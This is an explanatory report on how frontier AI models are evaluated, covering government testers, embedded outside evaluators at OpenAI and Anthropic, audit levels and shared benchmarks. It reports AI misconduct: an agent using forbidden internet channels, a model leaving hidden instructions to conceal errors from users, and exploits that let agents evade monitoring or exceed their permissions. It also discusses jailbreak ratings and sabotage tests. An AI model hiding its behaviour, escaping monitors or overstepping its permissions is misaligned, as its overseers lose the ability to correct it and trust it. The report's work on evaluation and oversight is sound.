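| **Independence** | Has a product to sell | Has no product, but faces political pressure and may need the developer's goodwill |
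| **Comparability** | Chooses its own tests and baselines | Can run one test on many companies' models |
| **Speed** | Can test at any time and repeat tests after each change | Has to wait for access, then finish before the launch date |

Governments have the clearest advantage in testing for threats that companies cannot legally or safely study, such as nuclear weapons. A government laboratory can examine whether a model's answer would give a hostile group knowledge it lacks, while a company may only be able to judge whether the answer looks technical.

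Developers can test models faster and with more access than governments can, and this advantage has grown as the danger has moved to earlier stages of development. For example, the internal model behind the Hugging Face incident first used forbidden channels during training, when no pre-deployment agreement would have given government testers access to it.

Testers' independence is harder to judge. A tester that relies on a developer for access to future models has a reason to soften its criticism of current ones. AISI published its report on Astra's supply-chain attacks within a month of the launch, even though the result was embarrassing for OpenAI, which is some evidence that it resists this pressure. But outsiders cannot see what AISI chose not to publish. Political pressure is better documented, at least in the US, where officials stopped a civilian centre from publishing its assessments.

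### Refusal and silence

If a developer refuses access in Britain, AISI can't test the model until it is public. It can still examine the safeguards then, but the model's own refusals and filters may hide its full ability, and criminals can try the model by that point too. The US framework has no penalty for refusing either, but the government can cause problems for a developer in other ways, as the export-control order against Anthropic showed. A company might agree to a "voluntary" test because it fears what officials could do if it refused.

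The public may also not know when a developer refuses to let a government test a model. It learned that AISI had no access to Mythos 5.1 from a letter that AISI's director sent to a parliamentary committee. Without it, a reader might have assumed that AISI had tested the model and found nothing worth reporting.

Outsiders also cannot tell why a government stays silent after testing a model. Officials may be giving the company time to repair a vulnerability, which is a good reason for delay. They may instead have found nothing, run out of time, or decided not to embarrass a company that the administration supports. The developer can still truthfully announce that the government tested its model, and customers may take this as approval.

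Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute, told the Associated Press that the administration was treating model safety as a matter for national security and secrecy, at the expense of consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. The news agency contrasted AI with cars, which a federal agency crash-tests before sharing the data with the public. The comparison is fair when it comes to publishing results, but less so for access, because a government can buy a new car but not an unreleased model.

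Governments could publish much about their tests without helping attackers. Even if they kept the scores secret, they could name the model, give the test dates, and say which version they received and whether its safeguards were on. Readers could then tell a thorough test from a brief one. In August 2026 members of Congress began asking why CAISSI had stopped releasing its reports. The White House did not answer specific questions that the Associated Press asked about the centre in November.

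## What can independent evaluators check?

Independent evaluators can test a model, which shows what it did under the conditions of the test. They can also examine the company to learn how staff trained the model, whether the monitoring works, and how staff responded to warnings. Until 2026, outside evaluators mostly tested models. The failures in the summer of 2026 led many people to want them to examine companies too.

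### From the finished model to the company's records

OpenAI has given outside teams early versions of its models since GPT-4, according to its *Strengthening safety with external testing*. For GPT-5, evaluators used their own methods to test hacking, laboratory planning, deception and long autonomous tasks. TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research* reports that developers generally called in outsiders only shortly before launch.

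By then, evaluators can measure what a model can do, but they can't watch its behaviour develop. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, argued in September 2026 that testing the final version could not have caught the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI has published another example. During training, GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving instructions for its future versions to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. An evaluator with only the finished model might never see these instructions. The training records could show when the model began leaving them and whether training had rewarded it for doing so.

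Training data can also help evaluators interpret a good test score. John Steidley of Palisade Research, an AI safety group, has pointed out that when a model does well on a test of whether it resists being shut down, outsiders need the training data to know whether the developer trained it to do well on that test.

Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access to Maintain State of the Art* (2026) accepts that black-box tests, which use only a model's inputs and outputs, give a useful first assessment. It calls for deeper access for threats such as deception, where the output itself may mislead.

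| What the evaluator can use | What it can reveal | What may stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| The public product | Whether safeguards hold up against ordinary users | The model's full ability |
| An unreleased model | Abilities and behaviour, while there is still time to fix problems | How the behaviour arose |
| The model's written reasoning, and checkpoints (versions saved during training) | Signs of planned deception, and when a behaviour first appeared | Whether training rewarded it |
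| Training data and test logs | Whether the developer trained the model for a test, and whether it reported the scores accurately | What staff knew |
| Internal code and monitoring systems | Whether an agent inside the company could avoid detection | How staff respond to an alert |
| Staff, messages and records of decisions | Whether people followed company policy and acted on warnings | Anything that nobody recorded or mentions |

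In a pilot at OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August 2026, two non-profits, METR and Redwood Research, had the fifth kind of access. Each sent one researcher, who could use internal code and documents and speak to some technical staff. The researchers found an exploit that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. Testing a chatbot from outside would have been very unlikely to reveal this exploit. The researchers also found a possible way for OpenAI's coding agents to get around security restrictions and act with their users' full permissions.

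OpenAI received a 61-page report, but the evaluators agreed to publish only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact that summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose what it had redacted. OpenAI told them it had patched the vulnerabilities that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

### What a credible audit needs

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a fuller examination, in which auditors would verify a developer's safety and security claims and compare its systems and practices with its own policies, the law and industry best practice. They would need secure access to confidential material, including training processes, governance records and interviews with staff.

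The audits would cover four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the system, theft of models or data, and wider social effects such as addiction to AI. They would cover the whole company because harm can arise from how a model, computing hardware and management work together, even if the company never releases the model.

"An outside auditor reviewed our safeguards" could describe a week with a chatbot or a year with the company's records. The paper therefore defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an audit deserves:

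- AAL-1 is the best of current practice, and the paper recommends it as a baseline for all frontier AI.
- AAL-2 involves more confidential information, less reliance on the company's word and a broader look at the organisation. The paper recommends it as a near-term goal for the leading developers.
- AAL-3 takes still fewer of the company's claims for granted. It is not yet feasible.
- AAL-4 would let auditors rule out any deception by the company that was serious enough to matter. This is not yet feasible either.

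Under this scheme, no audit available today can rule out that a developer is seriously deceiving its auditors, even when the audit's report is reassuring.

Brundage and colleagues also set conditions for independence. Auditors would have to disclose their financial relationships, and standard terms would stop companies from seeking out a favourable auditor. People moving between industry and audit jobs would have to wait out a cooling-off period. Auditors could choose their own measures instead of only checking those the company picked. Companies could correct factual errors but not influence the conclusions, and a finding would lapse once its assumptions no longer held.

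The last condition would matter a good deal. An audit of OpenAI's monitoring in July would soon have been outdated, because the company was expanding the system while METR and Redwood examined it.

Several contributors to the paper worked at METR, Apollo and Transluce, which OpenAI has since engaged. They stand to benefit if developers commission more outside assessments, but the paper also calls for accreditation and a body to audit the auditors, which would make their own work harder.

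### Six days with the Hugging Face records

METR's best-known examination of a company is its investigation of the Hugging Face incident, published on 26 August. Two METR staff and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood carried it out. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), they initially had two days on site. OpenAI invited them back twice, for six days in total.

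The three researchers had too much material to read themselves, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they acknowledged had much worse judgment than human researchers. Greenblatt wrote afterwards that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. Mother Jones concluded that this was "not exactly a complete study", which is fair, although readers know about the weakness because the researchers disclosed it. More people and more time would have helped more than better access to the same logs.

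METR does not accept payment for this work, according to METR's *Featured Research*, but Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access and tokens. This support is worth less than a consultant's fee, and METR could hardly test the models without it. But an unpaid evaluator can still lose its access if it annoys a developer, so it is not fully independent either.

Some critics, including the former White House AI adviser David Sacks, doubt that METR is independent, because it has ties to people who work for Anthropic or have invested in it. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, METR says that neither AI companies nor their executives fund it. This answer addresses direct funding but not personal ties, which are harder for a reader to assess.

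It also matters who controls the text of an evaluation summary. METR assessed whether Claude Opus 5.5 could speed up AI research, again without pay. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic could review and edit the summary, and that METR approved the final wording. METR disclosed this arrangement and said that the summary did not assess the model's alignment. A customer who read only that "METR evaluated Opus 5.5" might assume that alignment was covered.

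### How embedded evaluation began

Outside evaluators had worked at AI developers for short periods before any company promised them ongoing access. In a project METR published in March 2026, a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities.

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, pledged in an essay to have independent evaluators work inside the company. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised the same day to match him, and spoke of "employee-like access". Satya Nadella of Microsoft welcomed the idea, but said a handful of organisations should not control the oversight.

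Six days later Anthropic chose Accenture, a consulting company. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) said that Accenture's AI business, Faculty, would red-team models, assess their alignment and test their safeguards. The evaluators would have access "comparable to an employee's". They could watch models develop in training, follow decisions about them, talk to staff directly and report incidents.

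Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for such work. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture "embedded evaluator" partnership* reports that the partnership is not exclusive, so Anthropic can bring in other evaluators and Accenture can work for other developers.

The main objection is that Accenture and Anthropic already do business together. They announced a partnership in December 2025 and run a joint business group. Accenture also earns money by helping companies and governments use AI. If Faculty's evaluators found a serious fault in Claude, their report could hurt a business that their employer shares with Anthropic.

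Because of its size, Accenture can probably supply more people than a small non-profit, and it could survive losing one evaluation contract. But it could also lose its joint business with Anthropic. Anthropic could reduce this conflict of interest by letting evaluators with no such ties examine the same evidence.

Anthropic will also fund Accenture's work directly, though it says that in the long term the money should come from pooled or government sources, a point Stanciuc (2026) highlights in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*. Anthropic says the work is too urgent to wait, and a pooled fund would certainly take time to set up. Anthropic was also discussing an arrangement in which METR would do part of the work and fund that part itself.

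### OpenAI's four evaluators

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, California had just sued the company, alleging that the Hugging Face incident was one of 80 that showed a "loss of control". OpenAI linked the agreements to its commitments under the White House Accord.

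| Evaluator | Task | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models could secretly work against their developer, and whether safeguards would detect it | Selected models and checkpoints, relevant training data, monitoring records, approved staff | Two reports, with redactions of confidential material |
| METR | Look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and separately test its monitors | For the first task, checkpoints and records from that run, within agreed limits | Findings, after OpenAI redacts confidential material |
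| Transluce | Find gaps in OpenAI's own alignment evaluations | Models, safety documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved | Findings, after OpenAI redacts confidential material |
| Goodfire | Study models' internal workings during training, to find and correct unwanted behaviour | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some findings made public |

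Apollo has published the most detailed terms. Six of its staff will spend four months at OpenAI and test four claims: that training did not encourage models to undermine human control, that hard tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

To check the first claim, Apollo needs more than the finished model. It can examine the training data and rewards to see whether a model was ever rewarded for evading its instructions, then test checkpoints from before and after that happened. But if OpenAI chose the checkpoints badly, Apollo could miss when the behaviour began.

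OpenAI may withhold material because of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, but not because it is unflattering. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's rules on publication. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence, and Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from talking to OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal.

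Under these terms, OpenAI can keep an embarrassing detail out of a report, but it would be hard to hide the omission from readers. These terms are better than those of the summer pilot, in which the evaluators could not independently disclose redactions.

METR can set its own priorities and design its own searches and experiments within the training run that OpenAI has selected. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that this work would be narrower than the assessment METR had proposed in October. OpenAI selected its largest run, which is reasonable because that run is probably the most likely to produce new abilities, but a model trained in a smaller run can also misbehave.

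Goodfire's role is closest to that of a contractor. Its work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers, who will use it to improve the models. Mowshowitz makes the same comparison, though he welcomes the help. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal is some evidence of independence, but the possibility of another offer gives Goodfire a reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI.

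METR takes no payment for its evaluations. Neither ITPro nor Mother Jones reports who pays for the work of the other three evaluators. Those three should disclose this in their reports, because a reader cannot judge an evaluator's independence without knowing who funds it.

### Is this employee-level access?

Critics argue that the November agreements fall well short of what Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four evaluators seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo, its researchers must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) includes her comments and the company's reply.

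OpenAI says no standards exist yet for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen its relationships with evaluators over time. Evaluators can ask to speak to employees who are not on the list, and there is a process for OpenAI to confirm things they have heard informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, says the evaluators have deep access to some of the company's most sensitive tools and models.

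Developers have reasons to be careful about giving evaluators access. Evaluators might take trade secrets to a rival, and some work for several developers. Few employees of a large company can read everything in it, so it is fair to compare evaluators' access with that of employees who do similar work. METR made this comparison in October, when it wrote that outside researchers should ideally have the code and infrastructure that an employee studying similar questions would have.

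By that measure, the access to models and training records may come close for the questions OpenAI has agreed to. The access to people does not, because an employee can ask a colleague on another team about a strange result without getting approval.

In May, before the Hugging Face incident, an internal OpenAI team noticed the agent's forbidden internet access, but OpenAI missed the warning. An evaluator with the agent's logs could have discovered the access, but would have needed to read the team's messages or talk to the people who wrote them to learn that the team had already noticed it. The critics are right, then, that these agreements do not provide what Altman promised, even if they are a sensible first step.

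The dispute sharpened because OpenAI had dismissed three safety employees in October. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for the outside evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face incident. After their dismissal, the three said they feared OpenAI was retreating from embedded evaluation. When OpenAI announced the November agreements, Korbak called Altman's September promise "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to walk back quietly.

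Boise State Public Radio's report includes no explanation from OpenAI for the dismissals, only the company's replies about the evaluators' access. The timing does not prove that OpenAI dismissed anyone for supporting outside scrutiny. But current employees may worry that it did, and evaluators need them, more than anyone else, to speak freely.

### What Google DeepMind has done

Google DeepMind does not appear to have named an embedded evaluator. Its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, publicly backed the idea in September along with other industry leaders, and Google has promised an outside auditor or evaluator under the White House Accord.

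Google has already taken part in one outside assessment of companies, alongside Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), each company gave METR its most capable internal models, along with the models' unedited written reasoning. The companies also supplied confidential information about the models' abilities, how staff used and monitored AI internally, and the pace of progress.

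METR wrote a private report for each company and then a public one. It could disclose only the confidential information that the companies approved. METR designed the exercise to be repeated periodically rather than at each launch, so it can cover a model that a company uses only internally. Google therefore let outsiders see considerably more than they could learn from its public products. But METR did not have the continuing presence inside the company that Amodei and Altman promised.

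### The Forum's minimum conditions

On the day Anthropic announced its partnership with Accenture, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations, including Geoffrey Hinton, Stuart Russell and Arvind Narayanan, published an open letter on what embedded evaluation requires. The letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), sets five conditions, and neither company's arrangements meet all of them.

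| Condition | Anthropic and Accenture | OpenAI and its four evaluators |
|---|---|---|
| Independence, with full editorial control, no other significant business together and no payment that depends on the findings | Not met, because of the joint business group | Varies: METR is unpaid, while Goodfire works mainly for OpenAI's researchers |
| Several evaluators with different expertise, who can report disagreements | Not yet with Accenture alone, though Anthropic has promised others | Largely met, with four organisations working on different questions |
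| Openness about methods, terms and findings, with limited redactions and direct contact with the board | Unsettled when Anthropic announced the partnership | Partly met: Apollo can explain its terms and redactions, but OpenAI can restrict the evidence |
| Protection from retaliation, including secure funding | Weak, because Anthropic pays Accenture directly | Best for METR, which does not depend on OpenAI's money |
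| Access equal to that of highly privileged employees | Partly promised: "comparable to an employee's" | Not met |

Anthropic has promised evaluators broader access than OpenAI has, but OpenAI has chosen evaluators with fewer obvious business ties. OpenAI's terms are easier to criticise because Apollo has published so many of them. Anthropic's promise sounds better, but readers will need similar detail to know whether Accenture's staff can get the access they want.

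The signatories allow redactions to protect intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security and public safety. They want a time limit on the redaction process, which would make it harder for a company to delay a report indefinitely. They also want evaluators to have prompt, unfiltered contact with the company's board, which could be valuable if the executives who receive a warning are the ones who want to launch the model.

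The condition on retaliation protects evaluators from lawsuits and lost funding, but it does not mention employees who talk to them. After the dismissals at OpenAI, that looks like a gap, because a right to private conversations is of little use if staff are afraid to have them.

Some signatories, including Jacob Steinhardt of Transluce, run organisations that could compete with Accenture for this work. They would gain from a rule that excluded large consultancies with other business at AI companies. The rule is still a good one, because those consultancies have a conflict of interest regardless of who points it out.

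### Do companies act on the findings?

Even an evaluator with excellent access can achieve little if the developer ignores its report. In *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (Belfer Center, 18 November 2026), Casper, Singh, Kamachee and Raedler looked for public evidence of how companies had responded.

Researchers collected 449 reports by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations from March 2023 to August 2026, containing 1,120 findings. They classed 211 findings as adverse results about an identifiable model or developer that could pose a credible safety hazard by the standards of developers' own frameworks. Of these, 179 met their criteria for significant risk.

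For 154 of the 179 findings (86%), the researchers found no specific and proportionate public response from the company. A response counted only if it was a definite measure, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and the company documented it publicly and credited the evaluation.

Companies may have acted on some of the other 154 findings. A developer might fix a fault without announcing it, so that attackers do not learn about the weakness, or announce the fix without crediting the people who found the fault, for legal reasons. The 86% is therefore the share of findings with no public evidence that companies acted on them, and the share that companies ignored could be much lower.

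The strict test is still useful for outsiders, because they cannot check a fix that the company has not documented. A company could solve most of this problem by publishing a short list of the serious findings it has received, with what it did about each and whether the evaluator has tested the fix. It could withhold sensitive vulnerabilities until it had fixed them.

Governments also did little with the findings. The researchers documented some effect on policy for 40 of the 211 adverse findings (19%), and only one of those cases involved binding action. They compared AI evaluators with oversight bodies in food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, and recommended formal procedures for access, response, repair, verification and follow-up. A duty to respond within a fixed period would be a modest start. The company could still reject a finding, but it would have to give a reason.

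## What role should industry have in developing the tests?

An evaluator with excellent access still needs a good test. At present, frontier developers do most of the work of choosing which dangers to test for, writing the tasks and deciding what score should cause alarm. They should keep contributing, because they have models and knowledge that nobody else has, but they have too much at stake in the results to choose the tests alone.

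### What each party can supply

Developers see new abilities first. OpenAI noticed the jump in Astra's cyber ability about a month before releasing the model, so an outsider who started writing a harder test at launch would have been about a month behind. Developers also have the computing power to run long tests many times, and they can supply versions of a model that rarely refuse requests.

Governments know more than AI developers do about who might misuse a model and what currently stops them. When Microsoft agreed to share its models with the US and British testing centres in May 2026, its chief responsible AI officer, Natasha Crampton, said that testing for national security risks depends on expertise "uniquely held" by such institutions and other government agencies, according to ITPro's *Microsoft joins competitors in handing over AI models for advanced testing*. Governments also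 have the authority to require a test by law or to refuse to buy a model that has not undergone it.

Charities, campaign groups and non-profit researchers do not sell models or answer to security agencies, though some rely on developers for access or money, which limits their independence. They may also know about harms that companies and governments overlook. For instance, a child protection charity could hear from families about a new way of misusing chatbots before any threat modeller thinks of it.

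Suppose a developer, government officials and independent virologists want to test whether a model could help a novice grow a virus. A developer working alone might write questions that are too close to a textbook. Officials might know which laboratory step most amateurs fail at but have no access to an unreleased model. Independent virologists could write realistic questions about that step, but the public version of the model might refuse to answer them. Together they could put those questions to an unreleased version that doesn't refuse them.

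### Why developers are tempted to rush

Developers would benefit if everyone tested thoroughly, but each may still gain by testing less than its rivals. A simple game with invented numbers shows why. Two developers, A and B, each decide whether to test a new model thoroughly or rush it out. The first number in each cell is A's gain and the second is B's.

| | B tests thoroughly | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
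| **A tests thoroughly** | 10, 10 | 6, 12 |
| **A rushes** | 12, 6 | 8, 8 |

If B tests thoroughly, A gets 12 by rushing and 10 by testing. If B rushes, A gets 8 by rushing and 6 by testing. A does better by rushing whatever B does, and the same is true of B. Both therefore rush and get 8 each, but they would get 10 each if both tested.

Now suppose both developers are subject to a rule that costs anyone who rushes 3 points.

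| | B tests thoroughly | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **A tests thoroughly** | 10, 10 | 6, 9 |
| **A rushes** | 9, 6 | 5, 5 |

With the penalty, A gets 10 by testing and 9 by rushing if B tests, and 6 by testing and 5 by rushing if B rushes. Both developers therefore test thoroughly, and neither incurs the penalty. Any penalty above 2 would have this effect, because without a penalty, rushing gains a developer exactly 2 whatever the other does.

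The penalty has to be likely as well as large. If inspectors catch only half of rushed releases, a penalty of 3 averages 1.5 per rushed release, and developers again do better by rushing. Preventing this would require catching more than two-thirds of rushed releases or raising the penalty above 4. Inspectors also need an agreed test to tell a rushed release from a careful one.

Liability could also discourage developers from rushing, without a joint rule. If a rushed model has a 10% chance of causing harm for which a court would make the developer pay 30, rushing costs the developer 3 on average. This deterrent fails if victims cannot trace the harm to the model, or if the damage exceeds what the company could pay.

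Reputation works differently because customers may punish a developer that rushes alone, when they can compare it with a careful rival, but have nowhere else to go if both rush. Suppose a developer loses 3 only when it rushes alone. A then does better by testing if it expects B to test (10 against 9), and by rushing if it expects B to rush (8 against 6). Since each developer's choice depends on what it expects the other to do, even a voluntary agreement can help, provided each can see whether the other is keeping it.

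Repeated releases also discourage rushing. If B responds to a rushed release by rushing every later one, A gains 2 once and then loses 2 in every later round. Rushing benefits A overall only if A values each round less than half as much as the one before. A company might value later rounds that little if it believes the next model will decide the whole race.

Sharing tests can also reduce the effort of thorough testing. If a common set of tests saved each careful developer 3 points of effort, testing would yield 13 or 9 where rushing yields 12 or 8, and developers would have a reason to test even without a penalty for rushing. This is probably the best commercial argument for developing tests jointly.

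The game has only two players and leaves out the public, who bear much of the harm from a bad release. A developer that stays outside an agreement can still gain by rushing. ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) reports that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has rejected industry-wide coordination on safety standards. A voluntary club cannot penalize a company that does not join, but a government can.

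### What the Frontier Model Forum has produced

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the following May. By July 2026, the Forum's *Publications* page listed 18 short briefs and five technical reports, most of them guidance on how to test or set thresholds. One brief from July 2026 covers testing in several languages for CBRN and cyber risks, which links the multilingual testing promised at New Delhi to severe harm.

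Guidance like this gives companies a common vocabulary, but it leaves them free to set different limits. Every member of the Frontier Model Forum has a framework that names advanced cyber threats as a key risk. Yet the Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) acknowledges that it can be difficult to set thresholds for those threats and to test whether a model has reached them.

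The Frontier Model Forum has had more direct influence on tests through the AI Safety Fund, a $12 million fund from its four founding companies and several philanthropists. The Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) records $4 million for 12 recipients in the first round and more than $5.2 million for 11 in the second. The fund is much smaller than the $1 billion that Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest in evaluation.

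One grant went to SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, for the Virology Capabilities Test. Its 322 questions, some with original photographs and microscope images, test whether a model can help someone work out what went wrong in a virus experiment. This skill is a better thing to test than textbook knowledge, because novices often get stuck when an experiment fails. Another recipient, Nemesys Insights, wrote about 1,000 prompts on bacterial threats.

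In March 2025 the Forum's member companies agreed to tell one another about weaknesses in their models, threats to those models, and abilities that could cause large-scale harm. If one company finds a jailbreak that works on several models, the others can fix theirs before criminals learn of it. The Forum's mandate is to share information among industry, civil society and government, but only its members signed this agreement.

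The Frontier Model Forum has also released a common scale for rating jailbreaks that unlock cyber abilities, described in *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats*. Assessors score how much ability a jailbreak adds, how wide a range of abilities it unlocks, how easily people can use it, and how easily they can discover it. A jailbreak that anyone can copy from a website and that opens up many kinds of attack should therefore rate far above one that takes an expert weeks to find and yields a single script.

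Anthropic had published its own draft scale in early July 2026 (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*). A scale shared by rivals is more useful, because a company that rates jailbreaks of its models on its own scale can make a serious jailbreak look minor. The Forum still has to find out whether different assessors give the same jailbreak similar ratings. If they don't, the common scale will make their disagreements look more precise without resolving them.

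### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other

In June and early July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their internal safety tests on the other's public models. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research helped arrange the exercise. Both companies relaxed some of their outer filters to allow the tests. To catch misunderstandings, they exchanged results before publishing them on 27 August.

*Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) reports Anthropic's half of the exercise, in which an AI agent held thousands of simulated conversations with the models. OpenAI's o3 behaved as well as Anthropic's best models or better. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were much more likely to help with misuse, and often gave detailed advice on planning attacks or building spyware after a simple, direct request. Every model except o3 was somewhat sycophantic,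 and all of them sometimes encouraged simulated users who seemed to have delusions.

OpenAI (2025) found that Anthropic's Claude models followed their original instructions very well when a user tried to override them, slightly better than o3. The Claude models resisted jailbreaks less well than o3 and o4-mini. In a test for made-up facts, they refused to answer up to 70% of the questions, which avoided errors but made them less useful.

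Both companies warned against using the results to rank the models, with good reason. OpenAI tested Claude with some prompts that its red-teamers had found by attacking OpenAI's own models. Such prompts may miss weaknesses specific to Claude, so Claude's good score was partly to be expected. Anthropic had likewise designed some of its scenarios around Claude's known faults.

Anthropic's software also put OpenAI's models at a disadvantage. It required models to request tools in ordinary text, a format Anthropic had built for Claude. GPT-4o and o3 made clear mistakes with tools in about 6% of all conversations, and Bowman and colleagues blamed their own set-up. Such mistakes can make a model look less capable of sabotage than it is.

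All this supports having several groups write tests. A company tends to test for failures it has already seen, using software that suits its own models. Bowman and colleagues wrote that no single team can explore all the useful ideas for this kind of test. OpenAI valued the unfamiliar scenarios and thought more standard software would make the exercise easier to repeat. It considered such standardisation a particular strength of bodies like the US and British testing centres.

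Neither company put a launch at risk by taking part in the exercise, because the models were already on sale. But the exercise took a lot of organising, and Anthropic expected such paired exercises to remain a small part of its testing. It thought publishing test materials for anyone to use would spread the benefits more widely. It had already been releasing some of its own, including a test of whether agents can carry out sabotage without a monitor noticing.

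### DualChem

In October 2026, Scale AI published DualChem, a chemistry test it made with CAISSI. Their partnership began in February 2025, when the US institute chose Scale as the first outside body to evaluate models on its behalf. FedScoop reported at the time that developers could volunteer for a test and decide whether to share the results with governments.

DualChem has 600 questions on subjects such as designing and making molecules. The questions are "dual-use", meaning an answer could help a legitimate chemist or somebody planning harm. Earlier tests concentrated on openly harmful requests, which are easier for a model to recognise. Experts selected the questions, and evaluators with doctoral-level knowledge reviewed them, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*.

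Scale tested about 30 frontier models. They typically answered about half of the questions correctly, and the best answered about 67% correctly. The models' judgements of how dangerous a question was often differed from the experts'. Even when a model identified a question as potentially dual-use, it usually answered it.

Models did not refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, contrary to what Madhu Sehwag, who led the research at Scale, had expected. This finding matters more than the accuracy scores because a developer could change a model's overall refusal rate without making it better at telling risky questions from useful ones.

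*CyberDualEval* (2026), a test published in November, points to a similar weakness in cybersecurity, as the models it covered did not distinguish well enough between low-risk and high-risk requests. It uses 430 vulnerabilities and sets three tasks for each, 1,290 in total, from analysing the flaw to demonstrating it to writing a working exploit. It scores a model's answers by how much of the remaining work towards an attack they would save.

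The DualChem figures come from Scale, and a score on written questions cannot measure how much a model would help someone in a laboratory. Scale also sells testing services, so it benefits if the government wants more tests like this one. Still, the division of work was sensible, because the government chose chemistry and contributed its knowledge of the risks, while Scale built the test. Max Fenkell, who runs Scale's government relations, told FedScoop that the government has to analyse the results and make the policy decisions.

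### Should the tests be public?

Fenkell also stressed that DualChem's questions were new to every model. He said that models learn widely distributed tests, so a government needs its own questions. A test whose questions are kept from developers for this reason is called a held-out test.

Jake Taylor argues for more openness in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* (2026). He helped set up the US government's AI safety work at NIST in 2023 and now runs the company Axiomatic AI. He wants CAISSI to publish a set of frontier tests alongside the classified cyber tests, starting with biological defence, child safety and ways to trace AI-generated material. Anyone could then check what a system does reliably, where it fails and how much remains unmeasured.

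Taylor supports publishing the tests, though security officials often object that a published test shows an adversary what to evade. He argues that cryptographers settled this question decades ago. The algorithms that protect US federal systems are public, and NIST developed its newest standards in the open, which is why people trust them. He also wants federal agencies to require evidence from the public tests when they buy AI, much as they already require validated encryption products.

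The comparison with cryptography is only partly right. A good cipher stays secure after its design is published because its security depends on a secret key, but a published test loses value once models have trained on it. The test questions are better compared to the key. Testers could publish how they chose and marked the questions, with some examples and the likely error, and keep the other questions secret.

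Mathematics is an easier case. A computer can check a formal proof, so outsiders can confirm a result in minutes without trusting whoever produced it. Taylor accepts that biotechnology and defence are far behind. No program can confirm that instructions for making a pathogen would work, and publishing the correct answers could help someone make one.

Keeping tests secret also has drawbacks. Outsiders cannot check a held-out test for wrong answers, ambiguous questions or a bias towards one company's models. The questions can also leak. Unless testers run the model on their own computers, they have to send the questions to the developer, so they need a firm agreement that the developer won't keep them.

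The Virology Capabilities Test is an example of a middle way, since safety teams, regulators and academic researchers can all get the questions. The Forum has proposed something similar for results, with one level of detail for the public, another for trusted experts and a third that stays private. The weakness is that someone must decide which experts to trust, and if a company could exclude its critics, it would still appear to have outside review but lose much of the benefit.

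Whichever method testers choose, they have to keep writing new questions. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, a study for RAND by Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026), found that many tasks in existing biology tests no longer reveal anything new about what models can do, though some difficult ones still distinguish between models. Testers could replace a share of the questions each year and publish the harmless retired ones, so that outsiders could check the quality of the old questions while the new ones stayed secret. This would take steady funding, which is harder to raise than a grant to launch a test.

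### Would companies write tests they can pass?

Critics say joint development would let companies grade themselves. Taylor makes this complaint about the industry-funded standards body that Demis Hassabis has proposed. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported in September that the three companies planned to start such a body without government oversight.

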